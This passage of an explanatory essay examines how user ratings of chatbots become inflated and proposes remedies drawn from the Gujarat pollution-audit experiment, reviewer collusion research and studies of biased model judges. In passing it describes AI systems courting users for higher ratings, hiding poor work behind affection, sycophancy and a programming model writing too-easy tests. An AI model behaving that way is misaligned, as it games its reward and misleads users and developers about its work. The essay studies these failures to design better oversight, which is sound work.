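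Carroll and colleagues suggest that no simple rule avoids this drawback. They compared eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each definition either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so restrictive that the system could not act in many situations. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

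This is a good reason to keep the warmth, but not to let ratings determine how warm the bot is. A developer could decide that, or let each user choose, and then hold the manner constant while improving the letters. Her ratings would all be too high by the same amount, so they would still rank the letters correctly. The manner has to stay constant from letter to letter, not just on average, because a version that was plain after its good letters and affectionate after its poor ones could pass a check on average warmth and still hide its worst work.

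## Remedies that separate the user from the system

A developer can keep the user's fondness and the bot's warmth from affecting the score it relies on, without trying to reduce either. It can have an independent firm ask for the rating, hide the answer from the bot, and have strangers judge some of the work. Sometimes it can measure results without asking for anyone's opinion. The best evidence for this kind of remedy comes from Indian factories.

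### Who asks and who sees the answer

If an independent survey firm, rather than the bot, asks the user about the letter to her landlord, she no longer has to be polite to the bot when she answers. In the worked example, though, her rating falls from 4.0 to 3.3 only if she also believes her answer can't affect the bot. If she expects the firm to pass her score to people who will decide whether to keep the bot, she still gives 4.0.

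The firm could withhold its results until the developer has chosen between the versions. The developer could then use them to find out how inflated its ordinary ratings were.

Hiding ratings from the bot helps only users who worry that a low score will make it colder to them. The developer also has to keep ratings out of training, since the next version can learn from scores the current one never received. If the developer keeps only an average rating over 10,000 conversations, training can't use it to reward a particular reply, such as one with an affectionate remark.

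### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements.

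Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
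- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

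Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was there.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

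Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for ratings because it suggests that the same person can be lenient under one arrangement and accurate under another. But these auditors had understated pollution to keep clients, and random assignment removed that incentive. The experiment doesn't show whether the new rules would have changed the reports of an auditor who was lenient out of fondness for a plant.

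Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of this was a reduction in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also enlarge the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

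They tested the four parts as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the readings. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

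More checking without the other changes seems to achieve less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, describes a second experiment that raised the average number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board cited more plants for violations, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis.

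The board adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose the pairings, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

### What carries over to chatbots

In this comparison, the system is the plant, the user is the auditor and the developer is the board.

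| In Gujarat | For AI ratings | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Randomly chosen outsiders judge conversations | The user chose her companion and stays with it |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Outsiders earn the same whatever score they give | A fund can't replace the bot's affection |
| Back-checks | Outsiders or outcomes test a random sample | No instrument measures how good an evening was |
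| Pay for accuracy | Outsiders earn more for matching known answers | The user has no fee to adjust |
| Fines and closure | The developer retrains or withdraws a version | The penalty falls on the user too, if she loses a bot she loves |

The second row shows the most serious gap. The researchers broke the financial link between plant and auditor by paying the auditor themselves. A companion bot's user gets her side benefit from the conversation itself, so the developer can't have anyone else provide it without taking away the product. The payments for honesty discussed earlier also work only if the developer can offer the user more than the side benefit is worth to her.

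So outsiders have to replace the user as auditor, at least for a sample. Suppose 10,000 ratings average 4.4 stars. The developer picks 400 of those conversations at random, and outsiders score them 0.7 stars lower than the users did. The corrected average is 3.7. If the gap between the user's and the outsider's score has a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the standard error of the correction is

1.2/√400 = 0.06

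The developer needs outsiders to read only a sample. With 400 checks for each of two versions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.24 stars.

The developer would do better still to draw the sample from all users, including those who never rate. In the earlier example, attached users were 10% of users but gave 53% of the ratings. If the developer picks users at random and then picks one conversation from each, attached users make up 10% of the sample.

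These checks correct the average but don't discourage the system from courting users. In Gujarat, auditors knew that a bad back-check could cost them money. To build something similar into training, the developer could use the user's rating as the reward most of the time. In a random share p of conversations, it would use the outsider's score instead and subtract k points for every star by which the user's rating exceeded it. If courting adds Δ stars to the user's rating and nothing to the outsider's, its expected gain is

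(1 − p)Δ − pkΔ

This is zero when k = (1 − p)/p. With Gujarat's rate of 20%, the penalty has to be at least 4 points per star. If the developer checks only one conversation in a hundred, it has to be at least 99, and one harsh outside rater can then do a lot of damage. A large penalty also discourages good personal help. A letter that suits the user for reasons only she knows will get a higher score from her than from a stranger, and training would penalize the difference as if the system had courted her for a better rating.

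Duflo and colleagues give another reason not to rely on rare checks with large penalties. When there are fewer back-checkers, they are easier to bribe and each verdict is worth more. A chatbot can't bribe an outside checker, but a system trained on the verdicts of only a few people can learn what they like.

The economist David Rahman proposed a test in which an employer sometimes puts an extra $20 in the till to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat, a test like this would have meant asking plants to pollute. A developer can run one more easily by mixing letters of known quality into the outsiders' work. Testing users this way would mean giving some of them bad letters on purpose.

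### When colluders choose their own judge

Random assignment works only if nobody can steer it, and academic reviewing shows how hard that is to ensure. Large machine learning conferences receive thousands of papers and use software to assign them to reviewers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) describes collusion rings, in which reviewers and authors arrange to be assigned each other's papers. The easiest way to do this is through bidding, when reviewers say which papers they would like to review.

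Some conferences abolished bidding for this reason and relied on text matching, in which software compares a paper's title and abstract with each reviewer's earlier work. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) found that colluders can manipulate text matching too. The reviewer removes most of her past papers from her profile, leaving those closest to her friend's submission. The friend then adds a sentence or so and a few keywords to his abstract to make it resemble the remaining papers.

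In tests on data from a 2023 conference with about 7,900 reviewers, this manipulation moved a reviewer from 101st to the top five matches for the paper about 92% of the time. Cutting the reviewer's profile down to the single closest paper, without changing the abstract, did so 41% of the time. When Hsieh and colleagues showed researchers some of the altered abstracts, the researchers complained about them more than about ordinary ones. But they complained about ordinary abstracts too, so a colluder could plausibly deny having altered one. The platform that runs many of these conferences has since added safeguards.

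*CABAL* (2026), a study of collusive bidding, discusses two other defences. Organisers can assign papers partly at random, which limits anyone's chance of getting the paper they want, or forbid cycles in which two people review each other's papers. The second defence would do little for ratings because a user who is fond of a system, unlike a colluding reviewer, wants nothing back from another rater. In the simulation in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), only reviewers with a paper of their own can join a ring, and they have to find partners in a similar field, so some willing colluders never find a partner.

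A developer can set a minimum level of relevant knowledge for outside raters and then assign conversations at random among everyone who meets it. Some knowledge is useful because someone who uses companion bots is a better judge of one than someone who finds them absurd. Matching raters to bots by interest would also select for knowledge, but it would let a bot's fans supply more of its ratings. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outsiders love a particular bot and add two stars whenever they judge it. With random assignment, they raise its average by 0.06 stars. If they can ask for its conversations and end up supplying half the ratings, they raise it by a full star.

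### What outsiders can't judge, and what they shouldn't read

In Gujarat, the college and the auditor measured the same chimney with the same equipment, but an outsider who reads a conversation doesn't have the user's experience of it. Outsiders agree poorly with one another about rapport, and they miss context that only the user has (see the section on measurement). They can judge whether the letter states the tenant's case, but not whether an hour's talk comforted the user.

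Outsiders may like the same things that charmed the user. Annotators often prefer answers that agree with the person asking, which is one suspected source of sycophancy. A stranger has no bond with the bot, so the joint part of the inflation should disappear, but some of the sincere inflation may remain. The developer can reduce this sincere inflation by showing outsiders only the finished letter and the facts it had to cover, without the bot's remarks about the letter.

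That would also help with privacy, which is a bigger obstacle for companion apps than cost. People tell these bots about their marriages, their illnesses and their sex lives. A user who has agreed to share a conversation may have forgotten what is in it, and the people she mentioned haven't agreed. Users may become guarded if the app warns everyone that strangers read a random sample, but the sample is no longer random if the app asks for volunteers instead.

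### Model judges

A language model can review every conversation with little embarrassment to users, and its ratings aren't biased by months of attachment to the bot. But it may have the same weaknesses as the system it judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models also shared errors across companies. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. Models acting as judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

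Those questions had right answers, and ratings of a letter usually don't, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they undermine the obvious remedy of using a panel. If each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each judge's rating has a typical error of one star and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten ratings has a typical error of 0.74 stars. Averaging a thousand such ratings would reduce the error only to 0.71 stars, while averaging ten ratings with independent errors would reduce it to 0.32.

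A panel also can't remove a preference that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Model judges also relied heavily on length, and their ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for people. The agreement with self-descriptions is the worrying result here, because if a companion bot describes itself as caring and honest, a model judge may agree for reasons that have little to do with how the bot treats its users.

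AI judges differ in how they rate their own answers, so a developer can't apply one standard correction. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Using another company's model as the judge helps only partly, because some judges favour whole families of related models, a bias that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls "preference leakage".

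One remedy is to compare the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes. Suppose a model gives its own letters 4.2 stars and other models' letters 3.5. The gap could come from bias or from better letters. If careful human readers give its letters 3.9, the bias is 0.3 stars. Kim and colleagues likewise advise calibrating each pair of judge and judged model against known answers. This still requires human readers, but only for a few hundred verdicts rather than millions. The readers also have to look for the right faults, since Anthropic's standard preference model barely penalised disempowering answers.

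### Developers who like their ratings

A developer that uses ratings only to improve its product is misled when they are inflated, so it should want an independent check. A developer that shows its ratings to customers or investors gains from inflation, which puts it in the position of the audited plants in Gujarat rather than the pollution board. If it hires the survey firm and can replace it next year, it has recreated the old Gujarat system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. The developer of a companion app funded by subscriptions may not want a check even on ratings it uses privately, because the conduct that inflates ratings also keeps people paying.

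In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Gujarat had a regulator that could impose an alternative, and industry had already gone to court, unsuccessfully, to end the audits. The researchers planned to fund the system by charging the plants a fixed fee. An app store or a regulator could charge developers a fixed fee too and assign the survey firm itself. Amazon's socialbot contest came fairly close to this, because Amazon collected the ratings instead of the competing teams. But Amazon had an interest in knowing which bot was best, and it is less obvious who would take on that role for a popular companion app.

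Even a willing regulator has to keep back-checkers independent of the auditors. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its results might weaken if the two groups began to collude.

### A work assistant and a companion app

A work assistant is the easier case because much of its work has observable consequences. Code passes or fails its tests, a customer writes back to say the problem isn't solved, and an employee sends a draft unchanged or rewrites half of it. The employer can also assign tasks at random between two systems with the same name, so that employees can't favour the one they like. Specialists then check a sample, partly because a system can learn to satisfy the outcome measure, as the programming model did when it wrote tests that were too easy. User ratings would still help find complaints but would no longer be used to make decisions.

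If a check takes a specialist 20 minutes at £60 an hour, it costs £20, and 400 checks for each of two versions cost £16,000. (The wages here and below are invented.) The employer also has to let someone read confidential documents, which probably means using its own staff.

The developer of a companion app can't disregard users' opinions, because enjoyment is much of what users pay for and only they can report it. An outside research group could ask users about their enjoyment and publish averages that play no part in deciding whether a user's bot is kept. Months later, the group could ask users, including those who have left, about loneliness and time spent with other people. A model could search all conversations for pleas and hints about ratings, and people could check its judgments on excerpts that users have donated.

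A ten-minute survey of 1,000 users of each of two versions costs £10,000 if each user receives £5. Paying three readers £20 an hour to spend half an hour each on every one of 400 donated excerpts costs another £12,000. For comparison, Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including new equipment to reduce pollution, and tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300.

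For the companion app, the larger drawbacks are delay and incomplete coverage. The developer would have to wait months for the follow-up to learn whether a version had helped its users, while competitors released new ones. The most attached users may also be the least willing to let a stranger read what they wrote, so the human readers would see fewer of the conversations where collusion is most likely.
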